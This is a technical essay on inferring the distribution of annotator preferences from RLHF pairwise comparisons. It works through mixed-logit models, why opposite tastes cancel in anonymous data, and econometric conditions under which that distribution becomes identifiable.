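# Recovering the distribution of annotator preferences from pairwise comparisons with Tikhonov regularisation

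## Many annotators, one pool of comparisons

Companies that build AI language models show people, called annotators, two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Annotators want different things, but developers usually pool their answers. Recovering the distribution of annotator preferences means using how often people in that pool chose one response over another to infer how many of them hold each kind of taste. This is an inverse problem, because it infers causes from their effects. Inverse problems often need to be stabilised before they give usable answers, and a standard method is Tikhonov regularisation, which fits the data while penalising solutions that are large or jagged.

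In the MultiPref dataset, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 response pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagreed on roughly 39% of the pairs, even excluding ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements the researchers classified by hand. In one example from the paper, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response spends 356 words on things to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. In another example, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other lists some ways.

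Some disagreement between annotators reflects stable taste. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Longer responses scored higher on average, and responses with refusal language scored lower. But the weight on length varied between people, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights are normally distributed, about one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, other things equal. Estimating the distribution of weights, rather than only the average, can reveal this minority.

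### How comparisons become a reward

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes through a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers fit the reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule of 1952. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

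Pr(annotator picks the first) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons carry information only about differences between rewards.

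The rule follows from an assumption about noise set out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). Each annotator has a settled utility for each response, adds a random shock to each from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, which gives the σ in the rule. The utilities in this derivation belong to individual annotators, but the standard fit uses one reward function for all of them.

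We can model each annotator separately with a linear reward, β'ψ, where ψ is a list of measured features of a response and β is the list of weights that the annotator puts on them (the preference coefficients). The reward is the sum of each weight times its feature. If x is the first response's features minus the second's, the annotator picks the first response with probability σ(x'β), where σ is the logistic function. If all annotators shared a single β, estimating it would be ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out.

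Suppose ψ records a response's length, in hundreds of words, and a score for its caution. An annotator with β = (0.5, −1) prefers longer and less cautious responses. One necklace response is about 300 words longer than the other. If the two are equally cautious, then x = (3, 0) and x'β = 1.5, so this annotator picks the longer one 82% of the time. An annotator with the opposite weights picks it 18% of the time.

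In deployed reward models, ψ is usually the network's internal representation, which has 4,096 numbers for a model like LLaMA 7B. Realistic data won't be enough to recover a distribution over 4,096 weights, so the question makes sense for a handful of named features. β also reflects both what a person prefers and how carefully they answer. Because the model fixes the size of the noise, a person with strong views who clicks at random half the time looks much like an attentive person with weak views.

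### From one annotator to a population

Now let β vary across the population, with density f, the mixing distribution. Draw an annotator at random and show them a pair with feature difference x. The chance that they choose the first response is

P(x) = ∫ σ(x'b) f(b) db.

The integral averages the probability that a person with weights b picks the first response over all possible b, in proportion to how common each b is in the population. The equation also assumes that β is independent of x, which means that the people who judge different kinds of pairs must be random draws from the same population.

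The forward problem is to compute P from f, which only requires averaging over annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators have the weights (0.5, −1) and 40% have the opposite weights. At x = (3, 0), the share choosing the longer response is 56.4%. Doubling the gap in length raises the share only to 59.1%, whereas a single Bradley–Terry rule fitted to the first figure would predict 62.5%. The share never passes 60%, however large the gap becomes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a mixture of different ones.

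Disagreement among annotators changes the shape of the curve, so the shape is evidence of that disagreement. The inverse problem is to recover f from P, or from a finite set of noisy choices that approximate P.

How hard that is depends on what the developer recorded. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically hold a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. These data are anonymous, meaning that they don't show which comparisons were made by the same person. However many comparisons a developer collects, anonymous data reveal only P(x) at the feature differences in the dataset. Linked data show which answers came from the same annotator, and a repeated code is enough to do this without names. PRISM is linked, since each participant held up to seven conversations. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous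 Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that large datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person to estimate each person's preferences.

Asking four people about the same pair measures P at that pair more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a person who chose the long answer there would also choose the long answer for other pairs.

Even with linking, the target is f rather than each person's weights, and f may be recoverable even when no individual β is. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Their population-level model still showed clear variation between people.

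### Where the model came from

Economists reached this equation decades before language-model researchers, while trying to explain why buyers facing the same products at the same prices choose differently. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009) traces this work from Hausman and Wise's flexible choice models of 1978 to two 1980 papers about cars, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Those two papers introduced the random-coefficients logit, also called the mixed logit. In 1995 Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes extended the model to handle market-wide demand shocks, and hundreds of empirical studies followed.

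Random coefficients were attractive partly because they made substitution more realistic. In a plain logit, buyers who lose their favourite small car switch to the remaining cars in proportion to market share, whether or not those cars are small. With random coefficients, similar products become closer substitutes. McFadden and Train showed in 2000 that the model, given flexible enough features, can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model. Applied economists mostly assumed that f was a normal distribution and estimated only its mean and spread.

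Logit models connect directly to AI because Bradley–Terry is a logit with two options. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the connection from McFadden's logit of the 1970s to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *MixDPO* (2026) brings the mixed logit into DPO, but lets only a single number vary, the strength of preference, rather than a whole list of weights.

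### Why the distribution matters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave an early general statement of the problem within AI in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, with the annotator's identity as a prime example. They describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who needed to know about it.

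They proved that the standard fit, with unlimited data, ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from ranking by average utility, as Shirali and colleagues show with an example of three equally common types of reader. The first type scores long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium ranks first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others. The model therefore learns to write medium summaries, which every type scores at only 1.

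Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. They tried it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict without any input identifying it. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of their score range cut that to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

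However, this does not recover f. The method draws the two responses' scores independently when it predicts a comparison, so it can represent that a response is divisive, but not that the people who like long answers are the same people who dislike hedging. The mixing distribution includes this link between preferences.

This difference would affect what a developer does. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between the long and the short necklace answer. If they are indifferent to length, the developer can ship whichever is cheaper. If half strongly want detail and half strongly want brevity, either choice lets down half the users, and it is better to ask users which they want, offer a setting, or train separate models. Current reward models are bad at distinguishing consensus from conflict, let alone indifference from conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested scored one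 response above the other about as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label.

### Not identified, or identified but unstable

Those two populations produce the same anonymous data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that if half the annotators have weights β and half have −β, their choices average to exactly 50% for every pair, just as an indifferent population's do. Uneven splits have the same problem. The 60–40 population from earlier gives the same P(x), at every x, as one in which 20% of annotators have the weights (0.5, −1) and the other 80% don't care about length or caution. The average weights match too, so the difference doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to maximise average reward. It does matter to one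 who worries about the worst-served users, because long answers annoy 40% of people in the first population and nobody in the second. When two distributions imply the same choice probabilities everywhere, f is not identified, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Single pairwise answers can't recover the part of f that stays the same when β becomes −β.

The other obstacle remains even when f is identified. Suppose we know that everyone likes length to some degree, which removes the ambiguity just described. In one population, half the annotators have a length weight of 0.5 and half have 1.5. In another, two-thirds have a weight of 1, and a sixth each have weights of about 0.13 and 1.87. The first population has nobody in the middle and the second has most people there, yet for any gap of up to 300 words, their choice probabilities differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. At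 a gap of 200 words, where the difference is close to its largest, it would take roughly 80,000 comparisons to reduce the sampling error to half that difference. The data determine f in principle, but a tiny error in P can greatly change the estimate. Bajari and colleagues note that even when f is proven to be identified, estimating it may be an ill-posed problem. Regularisation can help with this instability, but it cannot supply information missing from the comparisons.

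## What single pairwise answers cannot reveal

Anonymous comparisons leave out half of f, and a short calculation shows which half. Another way to write the logistic function is σ(t) = ½ + ½ tanh(t/2). Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. It is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Putting this into the choice function gives

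P(x) = ½ + ½ E[tanh(x'β/2)],

where E is the average over annotators. If an annotator's weights change from β to −β, their contribution to the average keeps its size and changes its sign. Two annotators with opposite weights therefore cancel, whatever pair of responses they judge.

Any f is the sum of an even part, f⁺(b) = ½[f(b) + f(−b)], and an odd part, f⁻(b) = ½[f(b) − f(−b)]. The even part gives b and −b the same weight, so its contributions cancel and only the odd part is left:

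P(x) = ½ + ½ ∫ tanh(x'b/2) f⁻(b) db.

Two distributions with the same odd part have the same choice function, however much their even parts differ.

In the 50–50 example from Chidambaram and colleagues, the odd part is zero, so the annotators look indifferent. Any other distribution symmetric about zero gives the same result. For example, a bell curve centred on zero gives 50% for every comparison, whether it is narrow or wide.

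The algebra for the uneven split is just as short. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the 60–40 split between b and −b gives

P(x) = 0.6σ(x'b) + 0.4[1 − σ(x'b)] = 0.4 + 0.2σ(x'b).

The population with 20% at b and 80% indifferent gives

P(x) = 0.2σ(x'b) + 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 + 0.2σ(x'b).

Many other populations give the same function. If a share p of annotators have weights b, a share q have weights −b and the rest have weights of zero, the function is the same whenever p − q = 0.2. The group with weights −b could therefore make up anywhere from 0 to 40% of annotators.

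For each pair of opposite tastes, b and −b, the comparisons determine the difference f(b) − f(−b) but not the total f(b) + f(−b). The total can be any number at least as large as the absolute difference, as long as the totals over all pairs add up to 100%. In the example, this means that at least 20% of annotators must care one way or the other.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Suppose each answer comes from a newly drawn annotator. The probability of a dataset is then a product with one factor per answer, either P(x) or 1 − P(x). The 60–40 population and the mostly indifferent one have the same P, so any given dataset has the same probability under both. No method can therefore use the data to favour one over the other. A Bayesian who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so, however many comparisons are collected.

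Recruiting more annotators reduces the sampling error in P(x), but the estimate converges to a value that both populations share. Adding response pairs supplies new values of x, but P(x) is the same for both populations at those values too, so choosing the pairs carefully doesn't help either. Showing a pair in reverse order changes x to −x, which adds no information because P(−x) = 1 − P(x). Telling the populations apart requires a different kind of answer, or an outside fact (for instance, that nobody dislikes length) that rules out one of each pair of opposite preferences.

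Opposite tastes also cancel in models that don't use the logistic curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader class of models in which the probability of choosing a response is F(t), where t is its reward advantage and F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). That condition only makes the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 100%, but it also makes F(t) − ½ an odd function, so opposite tastes cancel. The rewards don't have to be linear either. If half the annotators have some complicated reward function r and the other half have −r, each response in every comparison still has a 50% chance of being chosen.

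### The same loss without noise

Removing random error from the answers would not reveal the even part. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2011) analyses a model without logistic errors, in which each person picks the first option whenever x'β is positive. Doubling someone's weights β never changes their choices in this model, so only the direction of β matters. The paper therefore treats each person as a point on a sphere of radius 1, which is a circle when there are two features, and assumes that nobody has weights of exactly zero.

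A comparison with feature difference x cuts the sphere in half, and P(x) is the share of people on the half facing x. The hemispherical transform turns f into these shares. If two people are at opposite ends of a diameter, any cut that doesn't pass through them puts one on each side. A population with equal numbers at opposite ends of every diameter therefore splits 50–50 on every comparison.

On the circle, f is a sum of waves, where the nth wave has n peaks. The transform multiplies the nth wave by 2 sin(nπ/2)/n, which is 2 for n = 1, −2/3 for n = 3, 2/5 for n = 5, and zero for n = 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the even-numbered waves disappear. If the annotators form three evenly spaced camps, with density (1 + cos 3φ)/2π at angle φ, the share choosing the first response ranges from 39% to 61%, depending on the direction of x. With two opposing camps (cos 2φ in place of cos 3φ) or four (cos 4φ),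 the share is 50% for every comparison, just as it would be if tastes were spread evenly around the circle.

In any number of dimensions, the functions that the transform turns into zero (its null space) are the even functions that integrate to zero. Adding one of these to f leaves every choice share unchanged, and the sum is a valid distribution as long as it is nowhere negative. Gautier and Kitamura construct such an alternative in one of their proofs. They keep only the surplus on the more popular side of each pair of opposite points, then spread everyone else evenly around the sphere. For the 60–40 population, this leaves 20% of people at b and scatters the other 80% in all directions, so the choices of that 80% average out to 50–50, like those of indifferent annotators in the logit.

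Without noise, people's answers don't depend on how strong their preferences are. In the logit model, people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones. Noise therefore helps reveal strength of preference, but it doesn't help recover the even part of the distribution.

### What survives

The odd part does affect choices, and Bajari and colleagues show how to extract information about it from pairs of nearly identical responses. For small t, σ(t) is approximately ½ + t/4 − t³/48. Averaging over annotators gives

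P(x) ≈ ½ + E[x'β]/4 − E[(x'β)³]/48,

and so the gradient of P at zero is

∇P(0) = E[β]/4.

If two responses have identical features and one is then made slightly longer, the rate at which the probability of choosing it changes with length, multiplied by four, is the average weight on length. Third derivatives give the third moments, which are averages of products of three weights, and fifth derivatives give the fifth moments. The second moments never appear because the even-order derivatives of the two-option logit are all zero where the features are equal. The method requires linear rewards, weights that are independent of x, and feature differences that vary in every direction around zero.

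With b = (0.5, −1), the 60–40 population and the mostly indifferent one both have average weights of (0.1, −0.2). More generally, the population average of any odd function of an annotator's weights β depends only on the odd part of f, and the average of any even function depends only on the even part.

| Quantity | In terms of β | When β becomes −β | Do single anonymous answers determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
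| Average weight on length | β₁ | Changes sign | Yes, from small gaps in length |
| Share who like length minus share who dislike it | sign of β₁ | Changes sign | Yes, from very large gaps in length |
| Average squared weight on length, needed for the variance | β₁² | Stays the same | No |
| Whether people who like length also like caution | β₁β₂ | Stays the same | No |
| Share with a weight on length beyond 1 in either direction | \|β₁\| > 1 | Stays the same | No |

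The second row relies on large gaps because, when everything else is equal, nearly everyone who likes length at all will pick a response that is long enough, and nearly everyone who dislikes it will pick the other. In both example populations the share levels off at 60%, a margin of 20 percentage points.

The loss in the fourth row is serious because one reason for wanting f was to learn how different preferences are linked. Suppose half of annotators have weights (1, 1) on length and caution and half have (−1, −1), so people who like length also like caution. In another population, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1), so people who like length dislike caution. Both populations choose 50–50 on every pair, so we cannot tell them apart from single answers.

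Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of a reward difference across people. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, one for each observation, and most machine-learning methods are of this kind. With unlimited data, the total loss depends on the population only through P, so any two populations with the same P get the same estimate. In the PRISM study, single anonymous comparisons could have yielded the average weight on length but not the standard deviation of that weight.

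Even the average takes care to estimate, because the gradient formula is exact only as the gap shrinks to zero. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 60–40 population, using pairs that differ by 300 words, gives an estimated weight on length of 0.085 instead of 0.1. With a 100-word difference, the estimate is 0.098. With a 10-word difference, the bias is negligible, but the longer response wins only 50.25% of the time, and reducing the sampling error to half of that 0.25-point margin above 50% would take about 160,000 comparisons.

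### Can anonymous comparisons rank responses by average reward?

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of user, nobody can learn how responses rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons without information about the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for noise-free choices, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had proved a related result for Bradley–Terry annotators. The impossibility seems to conflict with the linear case, where the average reward of a response with features ψ is E[β]'ψ, so recovering the average weights from anonymous comparisons should be enough to rank the responses.

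The results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Shirali and colleagues allow each type of user to assign any reward to any response, with no features connecting one response to another. In one of their examples, 90% of users prefer response 2 by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer response 1 by 10.5. Response 1 has the higher average reward, by 0.6, but response 2 wins 56% of comparisons because the offended users can only pick response 1, however strongly they prefer it. A population in which everyone prefers response 2 by 0.24 would produce the same 56%. If these are the only two responses, no number of anonymous answers can show which one has the higher average reward.

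This changes when rewards are linear and the responses are nearly equal. Suppose a crude joke in response 2 offends the 10%, and a milder version of the response contains a joke a tenth as crude. Under linear rewards, 90% of users prefer the milder version by 0.05 and 10% prefer response 1 by 1.05. The milder version wins only 48.7% of comparisons, so response 1 now wins the majority. In the population where everyone agrees, the milder version would win 50.6%. Because the gap is smaller, the offended users are no longer on the flat part of the logistic curve, and the strength of their preference affects how often they choose response 1.

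Both assumptions are needed here. The curve compresses strong preferences unless the differences are small. Without linearity, we cannot reliably infer anything about the crude joke from a comparison involving the mild one, since the offended users might not mind mild jokes.

The size of an average reward gap can be even harder to recover than its direction. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with just two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, any algorithm's estimate can miss the average by an arbitrarily large amount. In an example Shirali and colleagues adapted from that proof, one annotator chooses the first response with probability 2/3 + τ and the other with probability 2/3 − τ, so the pooled share is 2/3 for every τ. As τ approaches 1/3, one annotator's reward gap grows without limit while the other's never falls below −0.69, so the average gap can be any number from 0.69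 upwards.

Linear rewards and small differences between responses are enough to identify the ranking, but to guarantee that a given number of comparisons will find it, a developer also needs some limit on how strong preferences can be. Another of Shirali and colleagues' proofs takes a population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number, and adds enough indifferent users to restore the original averages. Suppose response 1 is ahead by 1 on average. If 1% of users prefer it by 100 and the rest are indifferent, it wins 50.5% of comparisons. If 0.01% prefer it by 10,000, it wins 50.005%. Their definition of learning requires a sample size that works for every population with the same average rewards, and no finite sample is large enough because the win rate can be arbitrarily close to 50%.

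Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly the problem can be when such a limit exists. They put users' rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply reward differences by a number s before applying the logistic function, so s is the largest difference anyone can have relative to the noise. When each user answers only once, every training method does badly on some population. There, the best possible average reward is at least

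(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

times the average reward the method achieves, even with unlimited users. This ratio is 1.08 for s = 1, about 2.5 for s = 5, and 5 for s = 10. As s approaches zero it approaches 1, and the guaranteed loss disappears. Gölz and colleagues trace the loss to the curvature of the logistic function, which is also why the gradient formula works only for small differences. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with reward, averaging people's choices would amount to averaging their rewards.

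### What the standard fit ranks by instead

The standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Assume unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any reward it likes. If the model predicts a lower win rate for a response than the true one, raising that response's reward improves the fit. If it predicts a higher one, lowering the reward does. At the best fit the two rates must match:

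Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where z is a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so responses with higher win rates get higher rewards. The identity is older than AI by decades. According to Halpern and colleagues, it appears in work by Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

Borda count is an average of values of P, so it depends only on the odd part of f and anonymous data can determine it. But a response's Borda count also depends on how often each of the other responses is sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type scores three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score, at 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the second also has the highest Borda count. If the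 third response's share rises to 4% while everyone's preferences stay the same, the first response has the highest Borda count instead.

The researchers looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they had estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136 of them.

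Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which Borda count and average reward agree. Roughly, each annotator's departures from the average reward must be independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution. The stable differences in taste that f describes violate this condition. For example, someone who likes length more than most people will depart from the average in the same direction on every long response.

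For noise-free choices, a response's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's own ranking. Strong and mild dislike can therefore affect the count equally, because an annotator who detests a response can't rank it lower than last, and one who mildly dislikes it might also rank it last.

Some developers discard even the information that single answers contain. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the answers on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. With enough votes per pair, the 60–40 population then produces the same labels as a population in which everyone has weights b, so the labels no longer contain the 20-point margin or the size of the average weights.

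## Assumptions that make the distribution unique

Single answers couldn't separate a population split evenly between weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on length and caution from one split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They can if responses also differ in accuracy and every annotator in both populations puts a weight of 2 on it. For example, one response might be one unit more accurate, one unit longer and one unit more cautious than its rival. In the first population, the reward difference is 4 for half the annotators and 0 for the other half, so 74% choose that response. In the second, the difference is 2 for everyone, and 88% choose it.

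Including accuracy distinguishes the two populations because no annotator then has an exact opposite. The opposite of (2, 1, 1) is (−2, −1, −1), and no annotator in either population prefers inaccurate responses. Econometricians have proved that f is unique under several assumptions, which either rule out opposites or provide another way to determine the even part of f from the odd part. The results below also assume, as before, that β is independent of x.

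### A feature that everyone values in the same direction

Ichimura and Thompson proved a uniqueness theorem in 1998. Its central condition, as Gautier and Kitamura restate it, is that every annotator's weight vector β lies in the same half-space, meaning that some vector c satisfies c'β > 0 for all of them. If c represents accuracy alone, the condition means that every annotator likes accuracy at least a little. The vector can also represent a mixture, such as a large gain in accuracy with a small loss of brevity. The analyst doesn't have to know c in advance.

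Under this condition, if any annotators have weights b, then nobody has weights −b. The odd part is therefore f⁻(b) = ½f(b) at b and −½f(b) at −b, which gives

f(b) = 2f⁻(b) where f⁻(b) is positive, and f(b) = 0 elsewhere.

The data must still determine f⁻, so the theorem requires full support, meaning that the comparisons include gaps of every size in every combination of features. In the noise-free model on the circle, the hemispherical transform multiplies each odd-numbered wave by a known nonzero number, so dividing by these numbers recovers f⁻.

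Gautier and Kitamura note that requiring full support excludes features that are bounded or take only a few values, such as whether a response contains a refusal. Fox, Kim and Yang (2016), in *A Simple Nonparametric Approach to Estimating the Distribution of Random Coefficients*, add that the features must be able to vary separately. A model with weights on both length and squared length violates this condition, because changing the length also changes its square.

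The theorem doesn't assume logistic noise, but it can accommodate it. Gautier and Kitamura include a constant feature that always equals 1, and each person's weight on it, ε, acts as their random shock. What the data then reveal is the distribution of the direction of (ε, β), which amounts to ratios such as ε/β₁. In a logit population we can go further and recover the strength of people's preferences. This step is a derivation from the theorem, not part of it. Let β₁ be the weight that is always positive. Then

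log|ε/β₁| = log|ε| − log β₁.

The shock ε is independent of the weights, and because it is logistic, we know the distribution of log|ε|. We can therefore find the distribution of log β₁ by deconvolution, which removes the effect of noise whose distribution is known. The answer is unique because the characteristic function (the Fourier transform) of log|ε| is never zero. Its formula contains the Riemann zeta function, evaluated on a line where that function has no zeros. Repeating this calculation for each value of the other ratios, such as β₂/β₁, recovers the joint distribution of all the weights.

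### Can the data contradict a shared sign?

Gautier and Kitamura point out that the half-space condition is testable, since it restricts f⁻, which the data determine. For example, suppose two responses differ only in accuracy. As the gap in accuracy grows, the share of people choosing the more accurate response approaches 100% if everyone likes accuracy, but levels off at 97% if 3% of people dislike it.

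However, no dataset contains infinitely large gaps. Suppose 97% of annotators choose the more accurate response at the largest gap available. Everyone might like accuracy moderately, with a reward difference of about 3.5 at that gap, or 97% might like it very strongly and 3% might dislike it just as strongly. Smaller gaps can help separate these cases, but only through the exact shape of the curve that relates choice probability to gap size.

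The test also becomes much weaker if some annotators might be indifferent. In the 60–40 population from earlier, the share choosing the majority's favourite levels off at 60%, which rules out the assumption that everyone shares the majority's tastes to some degree. But if the analyst assumes only that nobody has the opposite tastes, and allows indifference, the data fit perfectly. The analyst concludes that 20% of people have the majority's tastes and 80% don't care. This conclusion is unique but wrong, and more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

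So an analyst needs a reason from outside the comparisons to believe that nobody dislikes the feature. Economists have such a reason for price, because buyers rarely object to paying less. Length is a poor candidate, given the PRISM estimates. Accuracy looks like a better one, although people who disagree about the facts may also disagree about which response is accurate.

### Small differences and a known noise curve

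Bajari and colleagues replace large gaps with very small ones. They assume that features vary continuously in some region around x = 0, however small, and that we know the curve g that turns an annotator's reward difference into a choice probability. As with the odd moments in the previous section, differentiating P at zero then gives moments of f, because each derivative with respect to x brings out another factor of β. With two features, for example,

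∂²P/∂x₁∂x₂ at zero = g''(0) E[β₁β₂].

We know g''(0), and the left-hand side comes from the data, so dividing by g''(0) gives E[β₁β₂]. The same method gives a moment of any order, as long as the derivative of g of that order is nonzero at 0.

The method depends on the curvature of g. If g were linear, we could recover only the mean of the distribution, and if it were cubic, we could recover no moments beyond the third.

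Knowing every moment isn't always enough to know the distribution. Bajari and colleagues therefore add the Carleman condition. If m_l is the average of ‖β‖^l, where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector of weights, the condition is

m₁^(−1) + m₂^(−1/2) + m₃^(−1/3) + … = ∞.

This condition limits how fast the moments can grow. If there is a limit to how strong anyone's preferences are, the terms never fall below some positive number, so the sum is infinite. For a normal distribution, the terms shrink roughly like 1/√l, which is slow enough for the sum to remain infinite. For a lognormal distribution, they shrink exponentially and the sum is finite. The moments don't determine the distribution in that case, because other distributions have exactly the same moments as a lognormal one, as Allen and Rehbeck note in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*. An analyst who assumes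 that everyone likes accuracy might well choose a lognormal distribution for its weight, since a lognormal variable is always positive. The moment argument alone couldn't confirm that choice, but full support could, because the deconvolution of log β₁ doesn't use moments.

Taking derivatives at zero is natural in annotation data, where zero means that two responses have the same measured features. In shopping data, zero can mean a product with no size and no price, so economists sometimes have to shift the features to make zero a realistic value. Allen and Rehbeck warn that this shift changes the assumptions, because differences in people's weights have no effect at zero.

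Yes-or-no features remain a problem, since we can't differentiate with respect to them. In 2009, Bajari and colleagues knew of no result on the distribution of weights for such features.

### Independent weights

The moment argument fails for pairwise comparisons because every even-order derivative of the logistic function is zero at zero. This doesn't happen with three or more options, which is the case Bajari and colleagues' main theorem covers. For two options, they assume that the weights on different features are statistically independent, so knowing how much someone likes length would not help predict how much they like caution.

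Independence lets us split up odd moments into pieces, some of which are even. The third moment E[β₁β₂²] is odd, so comparisons reveal it. If β₁ and β₂ are independent, it equals E[β₁] × E[β₂²], and so

E[β₂²] = E[β₁β₂²] / E[β₁].

In terms of the data, this is −2 times the third derivative ∂³P/∂x₁∂x₂² divided by the first derivative ∂P/∂x₁, both evaluated at zero. Similar ratios give the higher even moments.

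If E[β₁] = 0, the formula divides by zero. Another odd moment of β₁ can sometimes be used instead. For example, if E[β₁³] isn't zero, then E[β₂²] = E[β₁³β₂²]/E[β₁³]. But if β₁ is symmetric about zero, all its odd moments are zero, so β₁ can't be used this way. If every weight is symmetric about zero, every comparison splits 50–50, and the distribution can't be recovered. Bajari and colleagues' 2009 statement of the two-option result doesn't mention this exception.

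At least two of the weights need distributions that are asymmetric about zero. Suppose annotators like length on average, while their weights on caution are symmetric about zero. We can then use the average weight on length to find how widely tastes for caution vary. To find how widely tastes for length vary, we would need a nonzero odd moment of the weight on caution, but all of its odd moments are zero. With only one feature, assuming independence doesn't help, because there is no second weight.

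A bigger worry is that independence can give a precise answer that is false. The 60–40 population has the same choice function as a third population, in which the two tastes are unrelated:

| Weights on length and caution | 60–40 population | Mostly indifferent population | Independent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| (0.5, 1) | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| (−0.5, −1) | 0% | 0% | 24% |
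| (−0.5, 1) | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| (0, 0) | 0% | 80% | 0% |

In every column, the first row exceeds the fourth by 20 percentage points and the second equals the third. The odd parts are therefore identical, and so are the answers to every possible comparison. Someone who assumes independent weights will choose the last column, while someone who assumes that nobody has tastes opposite to (0.5, −1), but allows indifference, will choose the middle one. If the truth is the first column, both have the average weights right but are wrong about how tastes for length and caution are related. More comparisons would make each of them more confident without correcting the error.

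Independence is particularly awkward here because it rules out in advance any link between preferences. A weaker version avoids assuming the answer. Allen and Rehbeck show, in a broad class of models where the shape of the noise may be unknown, that it can be enough for a single weight to be independent of all the others. Their theorem needs derivatives that vanish in a bare two-option comparison, but the same idea carries over if we know that the noise is logistic. Suppose the weight on accuracy, β₁, is independent of the weights on length and caution, β₂ and β₃, which may be related to each other in any way. Then

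E[β₂β₃] = E[β₁β₂β₃] / E[β₁],

so the comparisons reveal whether people who like length also like caution. The average weight on accuracy must not be zero, but some people may dislike accuracy. Recovering the spread of β₁ itself requires a non-zero odd moment among the other weights.

### What the published version adds

In 2012, Bajari and colleagues published a second argument for uniqueness, which they stated for the multinomial logit. According to Fox and colleagues, the data must include x = 0, though not necessarily a region around it, and an open region in which the features of one option vary while those of the others stay at zero. The result also allows each option to have a constant advantage that is the same for everyone.

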